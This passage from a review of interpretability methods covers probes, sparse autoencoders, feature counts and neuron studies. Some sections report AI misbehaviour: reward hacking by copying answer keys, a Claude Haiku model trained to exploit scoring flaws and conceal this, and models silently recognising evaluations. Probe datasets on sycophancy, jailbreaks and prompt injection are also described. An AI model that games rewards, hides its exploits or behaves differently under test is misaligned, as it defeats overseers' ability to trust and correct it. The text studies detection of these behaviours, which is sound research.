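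The models may still represent proficiency despite this failure. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that under superposition, a linear probe may be unable to recover a concept even though the model represents it linearly. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also tried nonlinear probes, which failed to transfer too, but any probe can learn a shortcut if the training data contains one. The experiment does show that the probes' scores on familiar essays were mostly not evidence about proficiency in general.

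### Predicting activations from features

Both of these studies use the activation to predict a property. Researchers can also do the reverse and use known properties of the input to predict the activation. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), which borrows the distinction from neuroscience, calls the first kind of probe a decoder and the second an encoder. A decoder tests whether a property can be predicted from the activation, whatever else the activation contains. An encoder measures how much of the variation in the activation a set of properties can explain.

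An encoder helps with correlated properties because it uses them together to predict the same values. Suppose one entry of the activation records only a sentence's probability, and probability and grammaticality have a correlation of 0.6. A linear decoder that reads this entry will account for 36% of the variance in grammaticality, so the entry will seem to carry some information about grammar. An encoder that predicts the entry from both properties will give probability all the weight and grammaticality none. Leaving out grammaticality keeps the explained variance at 100%, whereas leaving out probability reduces it to 36%.

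*Beyond Decodability* (2026) applies this idea to language models under the name "encoding probe". Conditional probing, a method from 2021, compares how well a decoder does when given both the activation and a control variable, such as the word's identity, with how well it does when given only the control variable. The encoding probe controls for several properties at once and estimates how much each contributes to the overall variation in the activations.

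An encoder can separate only the properties the researcher includes. If the entry in the example recorded sentence length, but the researcher had listed only probability and grammaticality, the entry would appear to record whichever correlated with length. A property may also explain little of the variation and still matter a great deal to the model's output. *Beyond Decodability* describes its method as observational, so the method can't show that the model uses a property.

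### What a label marks

A probe can read exactly the property that its labels mark and still mislead, if the name of the label suggests something else. Wu and Wei's six datasets have names familiar from AI safety, but each label depends on a specific difference between two texts:

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | What the positive label marks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | The statement is false |
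| Sycophancy | The claim that a user makes | The user's claim is false |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the same content | The content breaks the clause |
| General harm | A few words of a request | The request is harmful |
| Jailbreak | A request inside the same jailbreak prompt | The request is harmful |
| Prompt injection | A request inside the same document, email or web page | The request is harmful |

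Sycophancy usually means that a model tells users what they want to hear. In this dataset, a user makes a claim and an assistant agrees in a fixed reply, such as "Yes, that's right." Wu and Wei supplied the reply, so none of the 20 models they probed generated the agreement. The reply is also identical in both examples of a pair, so a probe can get a perfect score by detecting false claims.

The task is harder than checking an answer, though. In one of the ten conversation formats, the user says they *don't* think a certain answer is right, so the positive label goes to the example in which that answer is correct. A probe that ignored the negation would get these cases backwards. Wu and Wei also kept only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model had classified correctly, so that the assistant would be agreeing with something a model could identify as false. This brings the examples closer to sycophancy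 in the usual sense, but only one model was used to filter the facts, and the label still describes the text.

A probe trained on the jailbreak dataset learns whether the request inside an attack is harmful, even in the one-fifth of examples that disguise the request with a code, such as replacing letters with numbers. Both examples in a pair contain the same text designed to make a model ignore its rules, and both end with the same refusal, so a probe that detected only jailbreak attempts would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The dataset has no successful jailbreaks, so a probe cannot learn from it whether an attack will work.

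Wu and Wei explain all of this, and such labels suit a monitor meant to flag harmful content, but others may misread the results. The error of their sycophancy probe fell quickly with model size, which means false claims by users were easier to detect in the activations of larger models. It doesn't mean larger models flatter users less, and Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which sycophantic behaviour increased with size. A probe for a model's own sycophancy would need labels based on what that model does, such as whether it abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees.

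### A signal that accompanies reward hacking

Some researchers say a model "knows" what they read from its activations, as in the title of *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure that determines a model's reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks.

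Goodfire found its direction by taking the difference between average activations, as in a mass-mean probe, on simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction meant, its researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither text is code, which is evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the training examples. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and detect cases that language models miss when monitoring written reasoning.

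These checks support the claim that the direction relates to cheating, but they don't establish that a model represents *its own* action as cheating. The direction is also strongly active when a model merely reads about rigged speed tests, so it responds to the subject as well as the act. During a reward hack, the signal might therefore reflect only the presence of tests and graders in the context. Goodfire's description of reward hacking makes this harder to settle because it includes reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation.

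A better test would have a model take the same shortcut in two settings, one where the instructions allow it and one where they forbid it. If the signal were strong only when the shortcut was forbidden, "know" would be a more reasonable description. Goodfire puts the word in quotation marks in the body of the article, though not in the title.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no labels. It uses two language models. A verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

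$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. After training, it was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. At first it wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To get these summaries, they showed Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They say this prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The later training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true.

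Many of the details in the descriptions are false. For instance, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text had not mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original, so they can't show how often claims about the model's reasoning are false.

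For those claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for outside evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. The training data is a strong check because it is independent of both the activations and the verbalizer.

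The method's most prominent use is to detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. The share of aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. It was 4% on ordinary coding sessions (2 of 50 sessions). The share rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction for being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

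The researchers conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness, though they add that a model's true belief is unobservable and that the percentages do not measure how strongly it believes anything. The experiments also leave open the possibility that the model could represent the recognisable format of a benchmark question without representing that someone is testing it. Making the prompt more realistic does not rule this out, because it changes the format too. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure sometimes responds to the topic. The evidence supports the claim that activations contain signs of a test that are missing from the model's words. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes well beyond this when it says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

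Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a different experiment, in which the right answer was known. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score models' answers. The model had also learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Automated investigators that could read the descriptions found the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the investigators.

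But the verbalizer was a copy of the same model, so it had also been trained on the documents about the invented study. An activation might have carried only a hint, such as an odd preference for chocolate in recipes, and the verbalizer might have filled in the rest from its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. An auditor may not mind where the information came from, but it matters for any claim about what the activation represents. Starting the verbalizer from a version of the model that had not been trained on the documents would help to show which information came from the activation.

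The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two Haiku models on four of five tests, although it explained less of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled. Each verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model also gets a more capable verbalizer, and better descriptions could come from either.

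## Counting features without labels

The studies discussed so far began with properties that researchers had chosen in advance, such as truth or grammaticality. To test whether larger models have more features, including ones nobody thought to label, researchers have to find features without labels and count them. These counts generally rise with model size, but most depend on the method as well as the model.

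### How many features a given width can hold

Larger models are usually wider, so they have room for more features. Because of superposition, the number of features that fit can grow much faster than the width, as long as their directions overlap only slightly and few features are present at once. In a layer of width 4,096, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. If ten other features are present at full strength while a probe reads an eleventh, they typically shift the reading by about 0.05 in total, because some of the overlaps cancel out. If all the shifts had the same sign, the total would be about 0.16.

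Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how this interference limits the number of features. They treat the activation as a sum of $m$ directions $\phi_j$ with strengths $z_j$, and read feature $i$ with a probe direction $b_i$:

$$b_i^\top h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,(b_i^\top \phi_j).$$

The reading is accurate if $b_i^\top\phi_i$ is close to 1 and the terms from all the other features add up to little. Suppose that at most $k$ features are present at once. Garg and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, the width $d$ needed to read every feature to within a fixed error lies between two limits:

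$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\;\lesssim\; d\;\lesssim\; k^2\log m.$$

The upper limit comes from giving features random directions in enough dimensions that no two overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $k$ is the number of features present at once. Those $k$ features can then add no more than $\epsilon$ to any reading. Doubling the width squares the number of features this construction allows, for instance from a thousand to a million. However, doubling the number of features present at once takes about four times the width.

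A nonlinear decoder needs a width proportional only to $k\log(m/k)$, which grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. A model could therefore store features as directions that no linear probe can read accurately, because too many are present at once. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much.

These results describe capacity, but they do not give a number for any particular model because the constants are unspecified and researchers don't know how many features a real model has active at once. They also do not show that training fills the available space, so whether larger models learn more features is an empirical question.

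### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for answering it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert\phi_i\rVert\Big],\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i z_i\phi_i,\qquad z_i=\max(0,\;w_i^\top h+c_i).$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $z_i$ are the direction and strength of dictionary entry $i$, and training also adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$ and $b$. This is the standard objective, except that it includes the length of $\phi_i$. Without it, the autoencoder could lower the sparsity penalty without making the strengths any sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

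The penalty determines how strong a feature must be to get an entry. Suppose a feature contributes a strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, and no other feature overlaps with it. Leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the loss, and including it at strength $z$ adds $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. The loss is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$ if that is positive, and at $z=0$ otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 3 gets an entry at strength 2.5, which lowers its contribution to the loss from 9 to 2.75. A feature of strength 0.4 gets no entry, even if the model depends on it.

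Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a top-$K$ rule, which keeps the $K$ strongest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. The researcher controls how many entries are active at a time, directly through $K$ or indirectly through $\lambda$.

### Counts at different model sizes

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report the largest increase. Most autoencoders read one fixed layer. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate, for each token, which layer matters most to the model's prediction, and train a single top-$K$ autoencoder on the activations from the selected layers. They ran it on 10 million tokens of text and counted the entries that exceeded a strength of 15 in at least four contexts. They call these "interpretable features":

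| Model | Width | Dictionary entries | Features counted | Share of entries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 14,022 | 43% |

The count rises 32-fold while the number of parameters rises 16-fold. Zeng and colleagues conclude that "larger models genuinely contain more decomposable factors".

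The table does not support this conclusion very well. Each dictionary was eight times as large as its model's width, so the largest model's dictionary had 4.6 times as many entries as the smallest model's. The increase also depends on the model family. The count rises 2.6-fold between the smaller and larger Llama models, with twice as many entries, but about 31-fold in Qwen2.5, with four times as many.

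The cut-off of 15 probably accounts for part of the smallest model's low count. Before training, Zeng and colleagues rescale every activation so that its values have a standard deviation of 1. This makes its length equal to the square root of the width, which is about 30 in the smallest model and 64 in the largest. If the dictionary directions have length 1, as they usually do in such autoencoders, a dictionary entry must supply half the length of the activation to pass the cut-off in the smallest model, but less than a quarter in the largest. The smallest model also had fewer entries active per token (32, against 128), which leaves more of the activation for each to supply and may partly offset the difference. Still, 99.9% of the entries in its dictionary were active at least once, but most did not reach the cut-off often enough to be counted.

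Counting features also doesn't show whether anyone can interpret them. Zeng and colleagues tested this separately by asking GPT-4o to rate the interpretability of 100 random features from each method. Features from their own method averaged 4.44 out of 5 on the 1-billion-parameter model.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found that the share of labelled concepts a model activates jumps suddenly as model size increases. They gave ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, about 26,000 exam questions on subjects such as physics and law. They trained one autoencoder with 512 entries on the largest model and labelled its entries with the help of a language model. To use the same autoencoder on the smaller models, they rotated each model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters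 activated under 5% of the labelled concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, and the larger ones stayed above that. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that models need a certain capacity to store these concepts.

This method measures how many of the largest model's concepts appear in the smaller ones, so it would miss any features that a small model represented in its own way. It also depends on the rotation, which can match two models closely only if they arrange the questions in similar ways. Sawmya and colleagues compared the similarities between pairs of questions in each rotated model with those in the 12-billion-parameter model. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, the same size at which the concepts appeared. The autoencoder always keeps its single strongest entry, so every question activates an entry in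 every model. A rate below 5% therefore means that in the small models, the questions kept activating the same few entries. Either those models did not distinguish the subjects, or the rotation had put their activations in the wrong place.

Their results on training suggest that the second explanation is worth taking seriously. When they applied the final dictionary to earlier versions of the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. The model is unlikely to have lost and regained so many concepts so quickly. More probably, the directions moved relative to a dictionary fitted to the end of training. Sawmya and colleagues mention such a reorganisation as one possibility.

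### Why the count depends on the method

The clearest evidence comes from studies that change the dictionary while keeping the model the same. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted an entry as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
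| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A count of live entries could put the number of features in this model at one million or almost twelve million, depending on the size of the dictionary. Part of the increase is real discovery, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. But the count shows no sign of levelling off, and they describe even their largest set as incomplete. Larger dictionaries also don't always produce larger counts. In preliminary tests by Sawmya and colleagues, the number of entries that were ever active rose from 32 to 211 as the dictionary grew from 32 entries to 512, then fell to 122 with 1,024 entries.

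The feature count also depends on the choice of layer. Zeng and colleagues found between 2,675 and 3,135 features in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model using ordinary top-$K$ autoencoders, depending on the layer. Selecting the layer separately for each token raised the count to 5,319.

#### Splitting and absorption

Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary subdivide entries in a smaller one. A small dictionary might have one entry for mathematics, and a larger one might have separate entries for algebra, geometry and statistics. Researchers call this feature splitting. In this example the count triples although the model has not changed, and either description of its content is reasonable.

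In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding to some of its own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a "math" entry that is inactive whenever a more specific "algebra" entry is active. The objective rewards this when the algebra direction already includes what algebra shares with the rest of mathematics, because activating the general entry too would add to the penalty or use up one of the $K$ places.

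Tian and colleagues measured an entry's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it responds to texts that contain what it appears to represent. They collected 15 texts that activated the entry, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. When people compared the new texts that failed to activate an entry with its original examples, without knowing which were which, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, so most of the failures were due to the entry and not to the new texts. Among 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in seven types of autoencoder and in dictionaries of up to a million entries.

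Both effects complicate comparisons between model sizes. Researchers usually give larger models larger dictionaries, which may divide the larger models' features more finely. Using the same dictionary size for every model avoids this but may leave the larger models with too few entries. A better comparison would use several dictionary sizes for each model and check whether the difference between models persists.

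#### Curved features

A model that arranges the days of the week in a circle arguably has one feature with two dimensions. An autoencoder has to describe the circle with straight directions, so it may use many entries, each covering a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the autoencoder as dividing $N$ entries among features so as to minimise

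$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N.$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of entries it gets, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it. If every feature is simply present or absent, one entry is enough for each, and $N$ entries find the $N$ most frequent features. A curved feature can keep gaining from further entries. Suppose that the remaining loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and the frequency of the $i$-th feature as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

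$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. When the researchers simulated a dictionary of 100 million entries in which only the most frequent feature was curved, the dictionary found just 3 million features.

They leave open whether this happens in real networks. Autoencoders trained on points around a circle kept improving as dozens of entries were added. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the autoencoders stopped improving early.

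#### Features that take up little variance

Another difficulty is that an autoencoder can miss features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same input, some simple and some complex. The networks learned both kinds well, but the simple features accounted for much more of the variance in the activations. Features learned earlier also tended to account for more variance than those learned later.

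An autoencoder mainly minimises reconstruction error, so it favours features that explain more variance. If two features matter equally to the output but one explains a hundred times as much variance, a dictionary entry for that feature can reduce the error by up to a hundred times as much. This bias could hide growth in the number of features with model size as easily as exaggerate it. If larger models mostly add complex features that explain little variance, a count of dictionary entries would miss many of them.

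#### Autoencoders on random networks

Some entries may not reflect anything the model learned. As with probes, researchers can test for this by randomising the model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with randomised weights. To score 100 entries from each autoencoder, they had a language model describe what each entry responded to, then use the description to tell passages with correctly marked tokens from passages with wrongly marked ones.

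In many settings, entries from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The score rose with model size in the random networks too, though they had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because their dictionaries grew with model width, so each entry could be more specific and easier to describe. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest model than in the largest, which makes the score least informative for large models.

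In random networks, entries at every depth mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. A random network's activations still carry information about the input token, which an autoencoder can recover. To show that larger models *learn* more features, a study would therefore need to also count the entries in random copies of each model, or count only entries that respond to more than individual tokens.

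### Neurons that recur across models

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary by counting neurons. In each layer of a transformer, the MLP step computes a long list of intermediate numbers before adding to the residual stream. Each entry is a neuron, which adds a fixed direction to the stream when active. The model's design sets the number of neurons, so researchers comparing models of different sizes look at what the neurons respond to.

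*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 100 labelled features in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could read only a few neurons. On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but individual features varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into more specific features, and many showed no clear trend. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), people saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly and predicted its response to new images. Across nine vision models, people did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

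Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They gave two models the same text, about 10 million tokens, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, and they call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

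For their most controlled comparison, they used pairs of Pythia models that differed only in the random seed for training. All the models had seen the same amount of text:

| Parameters | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share recurring | Matches before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
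| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The number of recurring neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.68. Doubling the total therefore multiplies the number of recurring neurons by about 1.6 and reduces their share by about a fifth. Comparisons between different model families, which covered language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, gave exponents of 0.5 to 0.7.

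The controls are stronger here than in the autoencoder studies. Untrained networks gave few matches and no consistent trend with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' activations no longer came from the same text, they found only 20 to 100 matches. A looser matching rule raised the counts but left the exponent in the same range. The growth therefore does not come from having more neurons to compare.

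To explain it, they assume that a model has limited capacity for giving features a neuron of their own. If $w_r$ is the importance of the $r$-th feature and $s_r$ measures how cleanly one neuron isolates it, the model chooses the $s_r$ to

$$\text{maximise}\;\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a muddled feature helps more than further isolating a clean one. If importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1, the best solution is

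$$s_r=\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\;\text{ otherwise},$$

and the cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to $\beta\approx1.5$. Like the theory of utility in Huang and colleagues' study, this one predicts that larger models extend down the same ranking to less important features.

It also predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in both language and vision models, using indirect measures of selectivity. As the vision models increased in size, GPT-5.4 judged more of the recurring neurons, and fewer of the others, to respond to a single coherent thing. These opposite trends could leave the average unchanged, which may be why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no improvement. In the larger Pythia models, recurring neurons also responded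 more often to code and mathematics. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model identified JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1.

This is the best evidence that larger models have more features of some kind, but it covers only a narrow kind. The method counts features that a single neuron isolates well enough to be matched in a second model. It misses features spread over many neurons, and it is only an assumption of the theory that these outnumber the neurons and keep growing in number. More recurring neurons also need not mean more knowledge. After only 1,000 training steps, the 410-million-parameter models shared 9,770 neurons, almost twice as many as at the end of training.

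### The case for studying neurons directly

Most researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that this was partly a mistake. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders.

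*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, re-examined InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the image model that had supplied much of the original evidence for superposition. It found that flaws in the model's architecture had overloaded the later layers. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99 to 100%. If this is right, comparisons of interpretability between models of different sizes also need to control for architecture.

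Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some had several unrelated roles. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

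How many roles a neuron appears to have depends partly on whether a researcher looks at what activates it or at what it adds to the model's computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. A researcher would count two features from the neuron's inputs but only one from its output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

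Counting neurons would let researchers compare models without a learned dictionary of features. Researchers studying the same model would start with the same units, and nobody would have to decide how large to make an autoencoder or how to align it with another model. Neurons also need no labels, but they do not replace probes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

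The change would also make the original claim less informative. If nearly every neuron has one main role, a larger model has more features largely because its designers gave it more neurons. It would be more useful to know how many of those neurons do something distinct, and how many the model needs. A total could still mislead, because a single fact can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

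*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended Goodfire's test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the required share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the required number rose about twentyfold. The share also fell with size in the other three families of non-mixture models. As with recurring neurons, larger models can look more complex when judged by the number and more efficient when judged by the share. This test comes closer than a dictionary count to measuring what a model depends on, because it removes neurons and checks the effect on the model's predictions.

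## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The argument's fourth premise is that the model uses the information a probe can read. No probe score can establish this, because training can leave unneeded information in the model's activations.

### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, distinguishing past from present could not help a network do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample in which tense did vary. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

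They then used other sentences to probe both sets of networks for the property. No word that determined the answer appeared in both the training and test data. In one type of network, the probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The results for subjects (78.8% and 79.5%) and objects (75.5% and 76.1%) were almost as close.

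Most of this information came from an earlier stage of training, because the networks started with word embeddings already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same type of network. These were small networks of an older design, but language models also learn from far more than any one task requires. Almost every property of text helps to predict some token, so for a language model the fourth premise has to specify a behaviour. A model might use tense to choose a verb ending but not to judge whether a statement is true.

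### What counts as use

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies criteria from that work to language models. Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the downstream part uses that information to perform the task, and an activation can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

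The last criterion is there to explain errors. Suppose that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the word is a noun. If the explanation is right, changing the activation from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT accept the sentence.

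Information alone cannot support such an explanation. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a definition based on information gives no reason to call the state wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require that a representation can be wrong, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failures, but it keeps conditions on use similar to Harding's.

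In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between represented and used information one of five principles for the field. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. They recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

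### Erasing, steering and swapping

Researchers have several ways to change what an activation carries along a direction. A small example shows how they work. Suppose that a model judges whether sentences are acceptable, and that its last activation has two entries. The first is 1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones. The second is 1 if all the words are common and −1 if any are rare. The output layer computes

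$$o = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2$$

and the model calls the sentence acceptable if $o$ is positive. Suppose also that half of the grammatical sentences and half of the ungrammatical ones contain a rare word.

The grammatical sentences then average $(1, 0)$ and the ungrammatical ones $(-1, 0)$, so a mass-mean probe finds the direction $(2, 0)$, which is $v = (1, 0)$ when scaled to a length of 1. The probe has an AUROC of 1, yet the model accepts half of the ungrammatical sentences because its output layer does not use the entry that the probe reads.

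For any direction $v$ of length 1, the usual interventions are:

$$\text{erasing:}\quad h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{swapping:}\quad h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Erasing sets the reading along $v$ to zero. Steering adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of $v$ to the activation. Swapping, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching, gives input $B$ the reading from input $A$. For example, an ungrammatical sentence of common words has activation $(-1, 1)$. Erasing gives $(0, 1)$, steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(2, 1)$, and swapping in the reading from a grammatical sentence gives $(1, 1)$. The output is 1 every time, so each intervention correctly indicates that the model does not use grammaticality.

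The interventions can mislead if the direction is slightly wrong. Suppose now that only a quarter of the grammatical sentences contain a rare word, compared with three quarters of the ungrammatical ones. The averages become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, and the mass-mean direction becomes $(2, 1)$. If we take a sentence with activation $(1, 1)$ and swap in the reading along this direction from $(-1, -1)$, we get

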